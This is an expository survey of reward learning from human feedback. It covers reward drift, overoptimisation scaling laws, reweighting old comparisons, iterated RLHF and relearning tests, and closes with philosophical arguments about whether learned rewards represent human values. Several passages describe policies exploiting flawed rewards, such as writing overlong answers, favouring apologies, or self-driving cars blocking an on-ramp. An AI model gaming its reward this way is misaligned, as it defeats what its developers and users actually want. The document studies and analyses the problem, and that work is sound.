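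The developer could reduce this risk by including the state of the backups in the text and asking people to compare the same commands with and without backups. This is the language-model equivalent of collecting demonstrations in two environments, and it works only for conditions that somebody thought to vary. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment leads to states very different from those in training, the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies, which for a language model include those of the base model.

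The positive theorems are hard to apply at this scale. Checking the rank condition requires knowing every state and the probability of every transition, which nobody knows for conversations or the internet. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and Villin and colleagues ran their tests in small simulated environments, not on language models. The negative results are easier to apply, because a single counterexample disproves a guarantee, and a large environment can contain a choice like the one between deleting and checking.

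## What happens to a learned reward when the policy is retrained

Even when the environment stays the same, training makes the policy's output less like the output people compared to train the reward. This can cause three problems, any of which may be called "reward drift". First, a frozen reward can become less accurate, so its rankings match people's less often on the new policy's output than on the old policy's. Second, the best-fitting reward can change, so refitting it to the new output gives a different reward even though people want the same things. Third, a frozen reward can fail to train a fresh policy, even if the policy that trained alongside it behaves well.

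### Fitting a straight line to a curve

All three problems can occur in one small example. Suppose the true quality of an answer of length a is 4a − a², which rises to 4 at length 2 and then falls. The reward model can only fit a straight line. If the lengths in the sample spread evenly on both sides of an average m, the least-squares slope is

Cov(a, 4a − a²) / Var(a) = 4 − 2m.

Samples centred on 1 give a slope of +2, and samples centred on 3 give a slope of −2. Someone who inspected both rewards would conclude from the first that people like longer answers and from the second that they like shorter ones. People actually value answers of about length 2. Fitting comparisons with the logistic loss would change the size of the slopes but not their signs.

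Suppose the developer freezes the first reward and trains a policy on it. The policy's lengths are initially normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A linear reward shifts the mean without changing the standard deviation, according to the exact solution for training with a penalty. A weaker penalty shifts the mean further.

| Average length | Average score from the frozen reward | True average quality | Pairs of answers ranked correctly |
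|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.75 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 8.75 | −0.25 | 0.0% |

The reward is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls sharply as retraining changes the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the optimised policy's output. A test on held-out pairs of answers from the original policy would not reveal this gap, because the reward still ranks 99.8% of those pairs correctly.

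The developer could instead refit the line after each round of training and measure the penalty from the latest policy. With β = 1, the average length goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, while the slope falls from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The policy settles at the best length even though no straight line describes what people want. But the latest reward is almost flat, so a fresh policy that started at length 1 and trained on it for one round would only reach an average of about 1.06.

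### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its output stalls or falls. Training makes this more likely because it favours answers that the reward mistakenly scores too highly. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the optimised policy weights the starting model's answers exponentially by their reward, so errors on high-scoring answers matter far more after training than before.

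Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

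Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell, following

d(c₁ − c₂d) for best-of-n sampling, and d(c₁ − c₂ ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here the reward model picks the best of the n answers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants fitted to the results. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The straight-line example follows the same formula, with c₁ ≈ 1.41 and c₂ = 0.5.

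Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In their experiments, penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

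Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove the overoptimisation, so length is only one of the features that policies exploit.

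Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence of at most K from its starting point, trained on M comparisons, can then gain at most

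σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. A developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

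To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each reward model. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 80.3% for √M. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger models when the labels had no noise. Either way, returns diminish quickly, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

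The theory assumes that comparing some answers gives no information about the others, whereas a neural reward model scores new answers by the features they share with old ones. The good fit is therefore a little surprising, and it doesn't show that the theory has the right mechanism. Nor is it direct evidence about people, since a gold model's labels leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiments.

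### Reweighting the old comparisons

Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's answers helps when too little data has made the learned reward inaccurate, but it may not help when the reward model cannot express what people want. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why.

Let L₀(r) be the average log loss of a reward r on pairs written by the starting policy π₀, and L(r) its average log loss on pairs written by the current policy π. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, standard training finds the reward r₀ that minimises L₀. To update the current policy, however, it needs the reward r₁ that minimises L. By definition,

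L(r₀) ≥ L(r₁).

The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only while π is the starting policy, which usually means only for the first update. After that, collecting more comparisons of the old kind brings the estimate closer to r₀, which is generally the wrong target, so statisticians would call the estimate inconsistent. The direction of each policy update is then generally inconsistent too, and training may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

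The section on comparisons described the same dependence on pair frequencies, but here the policy's own training changes those frequencies. The dependence arises only if the reward model is misspecified, as Ackermann and colleagues assume. In the length example, a reward model that could fit a curve would recover 4a − a² from unlimited samples centred on either 1 or 3.

Their remedy is to count each old comparison as often as the current policy would have produced it. The weight for a pair of answers y and y′ to prompt x is

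w = [π(y | x) × π(y′ | x)] / [π₀(y | x) × π₀(y′ | x)].

If training has made one answer three times as likely and the other half as likely, the comparison between them gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the person's choice do not depend on the policy, so they cancel out of the weight. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss on the old comparisons gives the same result as minimising the ordinary loss on new ones, without new labels.

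The correction requires the developer to know the probability that the old policy gave to every answer in the dataset. It also requires that the old policy could have produced any answer the new one can. Language models meet this second condition in theory, because they give every text some probability, but that probability may be tiny. In the length example, once the average has moved from 1 to 3, half of the new policy's answers are longer than 3, compared with about one in 30,000 of the old policy's. A dataset of 10,000 old answers would probably contain none of these longer answers, and weighting the old answers differently can't reveal how people would judge the missing ones.

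The theorem in the paper reflects this difficulty. If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C, then with probability 1 − δ the extra loss from using N comparisons is at most

4W × (complexity of the reward model) + WC √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

The complexity term shrinks as N grows. In the second term, offsetting a tenfold increase in W requires a hundredfold increase in N. Even with enough data, the guarantee covers the reward, not the policy trained on it.

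In a small test with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of four hidden units, three rounds of training with the full weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while standard training stalled early. For language models, the researchers refitted the reward once every 100,000 training samples and measured the penalty relative to the latest policy instead of the original one. They also flattened the weights to keep a few comparisons from dominating.

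The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred a policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

| Task and model | Starting policy | Direct preference optimisation | Standard RLHF | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
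| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The whole procedure clearly beats standard RLHF on summaries and does slightly better on chat, though only the first row averages more than one run. It is much less clear that the reweighting is responsible. Each weight was raised to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a thousand times as likely counted less than 1% more than a pair whose probability had not changed. In a separate run on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward and only measuring the penalty from the latest policy won 67.5%. The theory explains why a frozen reward can go wrong, but this run achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without changing the reward.

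### New labels for the current policy

A more direct remedy is to ask people to compare the current policy's answers. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system did this by having people compare new clips of the policy's behavior throughout training. Each round adds comparisons of what the policy now produces, which reweighting old data cannot do.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels before each, every round contributes (d/k)(c₁ − c₂ ln(d/k)). The sum is

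d(c₁ − c₂ ln d + c₂ ln k),

so the new labels add c₂d ln k to the final score. Four rounds add about 1.4 × c₂d, and each further doubling adds half as much again as those four did. The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds and that the two constants stay the same, which Gao and colleagues left for others to check.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model, again using a gold reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance for every method they tried of combining the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

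Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This also gave the model the most data, but even a mixed sample no larger than one round's data did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. That seems to conflict with the idea that a reward should fit the current policy as closely as possible. It may have happened because the policy in these experiments restarted from its original state each round, so the reward had to guide it through all of its training, including the early part that the older comparisons covered.

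Resetting the policy was also the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward may not correct a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one, partly because such a policy produces less varied answers and so has fewer alternatives to learn from.

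### Can the reward train a fresh policy?

A policy that learns alongside its reward can do well for reasons that have little to do with the final reward. Earlier versions of the reward may have guided it through situations that the final version scores inaccurately. The relearning test checks for this by freezing the final reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues ran a small version of the test on Atari games in 2018. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the test.

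One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers generated preference labels for pairs of clips from the true reward, using the Bradley–Terry model, so human inconsistency did not affect the labels. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

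More training improved the original policy but made the fresh ones worse, likely because of the clips the reward was learned from. A policy trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running, while clips from a policy trained for 1 million steps range from poor to good. After looking at example datasets, McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a reward learned mostly from good clips is a poor guide for a new policy, which starts by falling over.

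The learned reward failed differently in a second task, where an agent in a small grid world earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies mostly stayed in the rewarded room, so the data contained little about the other one, and a single reward network sometimes scored squares there higher than any square in the rewarded room. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five reward networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. Networks trained on different samples tend to make different mistakes where data are missing, so averaging reduces the mistaken high scores. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

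McKinney and colleagues found that longer training did not significantly increase failures in the grid worlds, so its effect may depend on the task, or on using neural networks to control a robot with many joints. The tasks were also simple, and the researchers did not claim that averaging several networks would solve the problem in larger systems.

Later work gives a more encouraging result for rewards that start from a human-written formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, began with formulas that led to bad behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a reward for high average speed taught self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars could not join. The method adds a learned correction to the formula:

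repaired reward = written reward + correction.

In each round, simulated judges compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Training keeps the correction to the written reward close to zero where that reward already ranks the two behaviours correctly. Where it ranks them wrongly, training mainly lowers the worse behaviour's reward rather than raising the better one's.

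The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained fresh policies in three simulations, with three random seeds each.

| Simulation | Fresh policies, usual training time | Fresh policies, longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Near-optimal | As good or better |
| Pandemic lockdown rules | Near-optimal | Better |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Near-optimal | Eventually worse |

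The written formula may explain why these rewards did so well. Where the comparisons contain no information, a small correction keeps the reward close to what a person wrote, while a reward learned from scratch can take almost any value. The insulin result shows that a reward that passes the test at one length of training may fail it at another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible, but it means the reward is safe to use only with a particular training schedule.

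### A description of values or a step in training?

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward cannot train a fresh policy should not count as reward learning. "At most, it is a preference-based policy learning technique," they write, in which the reward only helps the policy to learn. The length example supports them. Each refitted line indicated only whether longer or shorter responses were better near the policy's current length. The final line is flat, which is correct near the best length but gives no direction to a fresh policy that starts elsewhere.

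Some methods deliberately adapt the reward model as the policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. The paper proposes a reward model that also uses the policy's internal states and adapts as they change, so that the policy cannot exploit a fixed pattern. This may well produce better policies, but if an answer's score depends partly on the state of the policy that wrote it, the score does not measure only how much people value the answer.

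However, a learned reward can need refitting even when people's preferences are stable. In the experiments above, the true or gold reward never changed, so any change in the fitted reward came from the data, the model or the training. In the length example, the successive lines have slopes of 2 at length 1, 1 at length 1.5 and 0.5 at length 1.75, and a curve with those slopes is 4a − a² plus a constant. A model that could express a curve could learn this one from the pooled comparisons and would need no further refitting. Wolf and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their best reward models learned from every round and could guide a policy from its original starting point.

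A reward that keeps working for fresh policies is more plausibly a stored description of something people want than one that needs constant refitting, which is part of a training procedure. But people's preferences may also change over time, and a developer would then have to refit even a perfect description. To check for this, the developer could ask the same people to judge some of the old pairs again. If their answers are the same but the best-fitting reward has changed, the cause is the model or the choice of pairs.

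Relearning tests with real people are harder because there is no true reward for scoring the fresh policy. People could instead compare its output with the original policy's. If they clearly preferred the original output, the original policy's good behaviour would have depended on something in its training history that the final reward did not preserve.

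## Does dependence on the data mean that the reward does not represent human values?

The results so far suggest a general argument:

1. A representation of human values should change when people's values change, and stay the same when only the sampling of options changes.
2. Learned rewards change when only the sampling changes.
3. Therefore, a learned reward does not represent human values.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold without exception. Neither quite does, and how much of the argument survives depends on what "represents" means.

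### What should a measurement be independent of?

The first premise resembles a rule that psychologists adopted about a century ago, when they began to measure attitudes. The rule was that an instrument has to work independently of the object it measures. *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* illustrates this with a ruler. If an inch had one length on a desk and another on a rug, it would not be a valid unit. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone added that the rule applies only within the instrument's intended range.

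A reward that works for cooking questions but fails for medical ones can still be a valid measure of what people want from cooking answers. Similarly, a mercury thermometer measures temperature in a kitchen even though it is useless in an Antarctic winter, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. But anyone can see when the mercury has frozen, whereas a reward model gives every text a score, so the developer has to test it to find out where it works.

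Two representations of the same thing can also differ because each leaves something out. Photographs of a house from the front and from the side look different, but they conflict only if they are inconsistent about something both show, such as the number of storeys. The first premise should therefore allow two rewards to cover different parts of people's values, as long as they don't contradict each other where they overlap.

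The statistician Georg Rasch turned the independence rule into mathematics. When someone compares A with B through a third option k, the result should not depend on which k they use:

odds(A over B) = odds(A over k) / odds(B over k), for every k.

If A beats C at odds of 6 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat B at 3 to 1, and a comparison through D should give the same answer. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B is then a number for A minus a number for B. *Rank Ordering and Rasch Measurement* derives this model for rankings and notes that it has the form of the Bradley–Terry model. So Bradley–Terry, the standard model in reward learning, is also the model that makes comparisons independent of the sampling. Testing whether people's choices fit it is a way to test whether they can satisfy the first premise.

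Independence is not enough, though, because a measure can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists distinguish a *construct*, which is what they want to measure, from an *indicator*, which is what they record. A measure has *construct validity* to the extent that the indicator behaves as it would if it reflected the construct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to preference labels. It expects people with a genuine preference to give the same answer at different times and under different wordings, to act in line with that preference, and to answer related questions coherently. The question also has to mean the same thing to everyone. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently, but the average of their answers measures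 neither quality.

Validity in this sense comes in degrees, so a reward that is slightly sensitive to sampling can still be valid. But the first premise also requires a reward to change when values change, and some rewards fail that requirement completely. For example, if a strong language model writes every winning answer and a weak one writes every losing answer, the reward will be the same whatever people value.

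### Which changes count against the reward?

Two rewards learned from the same people can differ for several reasons, and only some of them support the argument.

| Why the rewards differ | What would remove the difference |
|---|---|
| Scale, potential shaping or a free constant for each prompt | Converting both rewards to a standard form |
| Too few comparisons, or too few that separate correlated features | More comparisons of the right kind |
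| A reward model that cannot express people's preferences | A more flexible model |
| Options that nobody compared with the others | Comparisons that connect them |
| Choices that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model | A better model of choice, or an explicit rule for weighting the comparisons |

The differences in the first row are usually harmless. Those in the next three rows can do damage, but they are faults of a particular dataset or network, and a developer can reduce them. Only the last kind persists when every pair has unlimited comparisons and every answer can have its own score. In the win-rate example, it determined which of two answers ranked first. But the people in that example disagreed, so there was no agreed ranking for the sampling to distort.

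The second premise is therefore true of some learned rewards and false of others. Refitting a reward with other reasonable sampling weights can help show which kind it is, but it can't show what people would have said about answers missing from the data.

### One population, two sets of answers

Suppose everyone in a population values an answer at 2 points for each unit of accuracy and 1 point for each unit of warmth. Two laboratories ask these people to compare pairs of answers. The more accurate answer is always warmer by the same amount in the first laboratory's pairs, and always colder by the same amount in the second's. Both laboratories collect unlimited comparisons and fit a reward with one weight for each feature, starting from weights of zero.

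The first laboratory can learn only that the two weights add up to 3, and training splits the total equally. The second can learn only that the weight on accuracy exceeds the weight on warmth by 1. The last two columns show how often people prefer an answer that is one unit more accurate, and how often each reward predicts they will.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | More accurate and warmer | More accurate but colder |
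|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| First laboratory's reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| Second laboratory's reward | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 73% |

If "represents" means *predicts choices over a given range of options*, each reward represents these people perfectly within its own range. The argument then fails, because a prediction about one set of answers doesn't have to hold for another. Ouyang and colleagues' tests on held-out contractors support this kind of claim about InstructGPT's reward models.

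"Represents" may instead mean that the reward *can stand in for people's judgement when a policy is trained on it*. Suppose a policy can write a cold answer with an accuracy of 3 or a warm one with an accuracy of 1 and a warmth of 3. People value the first at 6 and the second at 5, but the first laboratory's reward scores them 4.5 and 6, so its policy learns to write the less accurate answer. The second laboratory's policy makes a different mistake, choosing the colder of two equally accurate answers.

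Neither mistake would occur if the policy could write only answers like those in its laboratory's data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* argues more generally that a reward model matters only through the policy it produces, and that the reward has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who gave no labels. On this reading, the argument succeeds whenever training or a new environment takes the policy outside the range in which the reward is accurate. So a developer who says that a reward can replace human judgement should also say for which policies and which users.

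The most ambitious reading is that the reward *describes what people care about*. The first reward implies that people care equally about accuracy and warmth, and the second implies that they dislike warmth. Both are wrong, and the argument is strongest against this reading because neither laboratory could have discovered its mistake from its own data.

Reward learning can still find the correct weights, however, if the laboratories pool their comparisons. The weights must then add up to 3 and differ by 1, so they must be 2 and 1. Each laboratory had learned one of these two facts and guessed the rest arbitrarily. The pooled reward is correct because these people care only about accuracy and warmth. A real population may also care about a third feature that does not vary in either set of answers, and the pooled data would not reveal it.

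### Values or mistakes?

The thought experiment assumes that people's choices reflect what they care about, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. Even if the observer knows the person's entire policy π, the only constraint on the pair is

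p(R) = π.

Any reward satisfies this with a suitable planner, such as one that produces π whatever the reward is. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out all the absurd ones, because Armstrong and Mindermann found that some of them are very simple. The table shows three of these applied to someone who always carries tea slowly.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the tea carrier |
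|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 everywhere | They care about nothing and walk slowly regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | They like walking slowly for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | They hate walking slowly and always do what they hate most |

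Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Any correct explanation contains the policy π, since applying the planner to the reward gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. If the simplest explanation takes 10,000 bits and the extra code takes 100, each of these pairs needs at most 10,100. A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For instance, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation needs more bits than these pairs, but they do not prove it.

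Simplicity also does not rule out the opposite of a person's reward. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite reward explains the behaviour equally well with a program of about the same length. In the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time, this could mean that A is better by 1 point and people tend to choose what they value, or that A is worse by 1 point and people tend to choose what they don't value. Developers assume the first explanation, but no number of comparisons could confirm it.

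This objection applies even when the observer knows what the person would do in every state, so it does not depend on sampling, and watching the person in more environments might not help. A reward could therefore satisfy the first premise and still misdescribe what people care about.

But nobody seriously believes that people usually choose what they value less. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond favoring simple explanations. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

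*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Someone who picks the longer of two answers after five seconds may be saving effort, so the choice is weak evidence that they value length. The same choice made after long thought would be stronger evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. Resource rationality is also an assumption about how people ought to reason, so it offers a way around the theorem but does not refute it.

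The problem is most serious where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. People who choose flattering answers may value the flattery, or it may have biased their judgement. Both explanations predict the same choices, and a developer who removes the reward for flattery has chosen the second explanation.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Both the argument and the planner model assume that people have values before anyone asks about them, but psychologists have found that people often don't. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the experimenters asked about them.

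In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet set a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic contrasts this with weighing: choosing and pricing often rank two bets differently, while a pan balance and a sliding scale always show the same object to be heavier.

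The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would pick that programme. Slovic attributes the gap to people giving the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they make a numerical judgement. Two laboratories could therefore learn different rewards from the same people about the same answers if one asked them to compare the answers and the other asked them to score each one.

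In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic say that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Simon et al. (2008) found that such preferences help people make the immediate decision but don't constrain later ones.

Preference labels are similarly unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. One participant in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful prompts, a participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with nearly the same meaning. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

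Less consistent participants also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean that consistent people judge harm better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. The study also had participants rate prompts one at a time, and comparing two concrete answers may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

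Strong incentives can also make people more consistent. Slovic reports that the reversals between bets disappeared in experimental markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The casino bets were equally good on average, so people lost little money by reversing their preference. The road-safety result is harder to dismiss, because the options involved lives and the two methods gave nearly opposite answers.

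Constructed preferences are a problem for both sides of the main argument. The first premise requires the reward to stay the same when only the sampling changes, but showing someone different options may change what they prefer. If it does, the learned reward should change too, but it would have no earlier preference to represent.

An average over circumstances may still exist, but it depends on how often each circumstance occurs. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time when the question emphasises safety and 40% of the time when it emphasises convenience. With equal numbers of each question, A wins 65% of comparisons. If only one question in ten emphasises safety, A wins 45%. Both figures are accurate, but someone has to choose the mixture of questions before either can be called people's overall preference. Slovic quotes a suggestion that designers of such surveys should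 think of themselves as architects of values rather than archaeologists. For a reward model, that would mean choosing the options and wording deliberately and being able to defend the choice.

### The case for approximate inference

Researchers who defend reward learning as approximate inference can accept most of these objections. An estimate of demand for electric cars depends on a sample, a questionnaire and a model of choice, yet economists still treat it as an estimate of something real. A learned reward should likewise be judged by whether its error is small enough for the purpose and whether better evidence reduces that error. The two laboratories' rewards pass the second test, because pooling their data corrects both.

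The defence works best if people can inspect the estimate. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concede that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. Their method starts from an agreed list of values and learns a separate reward for each one. It then describes each person by the weights they give to these rewards:

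R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ.

Someone could then check whether the reward for warmth tracks warmth, separately from how much people value warmth. A change in people's priorities would show up in the weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the route-choice task, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn, as they did for the two laboratories. The simulations had known answers, which are not available for real populations. Someone also has to choose the list of values, and a concern missing from the list can only appear in the reward if it is attributed to a value that is on the list.

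### When values do not fit on one scale

The weighted sum also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

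If staying and moving were equally good, moving with a slightly larger income would be better than staying, yet many people would still be unable to decide. If a labelling task forced them to choose, they might split evenly between staying and moving, and evenly again between staying and moving with the larger income, while 95% prefer the larger income to the smaller one. No set of scores fits all three results, because the first two require both versions of moving to have the same score and the third requires their scores to differ by 2.9. The gap in the fitted reward will then depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Values that people can't put on one scale can therefore cause the dependence on sampling that the second premise describes.

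Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences carry too little information about values. Two people may prefer the same essay, one for its honesty and the other for its style. Their choices are identical until they see an honest essay that is badly written. To predict how people would judge something new, a system needs to know their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then acts. The middle stage can leave some options unranked.

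They still consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks where people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or getting help with mathematics homework. They also note that labellers usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions, which doesn't show whether it is good for the user overall. For broader systems, they want developers to replace preferences with standards suited to the system's role, such as what a good assistant would do, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards.

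That proposal has measurement problems of its own. To find out which standards people accept, someone has to word the questions, choose the alternatives and decide what to do when people disagree. A developer would still need a way to score answers against the standard, and that could well be another learned reward. The proposal's main advantage is that people can read and argue about a written standard, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

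### Does a training signal have to represent anything?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether rewards should represent values. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which developers have commonly used to train chatbots. In a simple version, the policy writes several answers, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average. If two answers score 3 and 1, the average is 2, so training pushes the first answer's probability up and the second's down with equal force. The reward's direct effect is to strengthen or weaken whatever produced the answers.

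In Turner's example, a robot receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, which strengthens its routines for recognising, picking up and carrying rubbish. It doesn't follow that the robot will want reward for its own sake, or that the reward measures how good a tidy room is. Turner therefore advises developers to ask what behaviour a reward will strengthen, and to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

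On this view, the conclusion of the three-step argument may be true but matter little. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for playing the right notes and an advanced pupil only for phrasing. Praise that changes with the pupil's level may be good teaching, even though it would be a poor description of what the teacher values in music. The successive straight-line rewards in the previous section worked in the same way.

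People disagree about how widely Turner's claim applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but argues that the conditions for those proofs do not hold in realistic settings.

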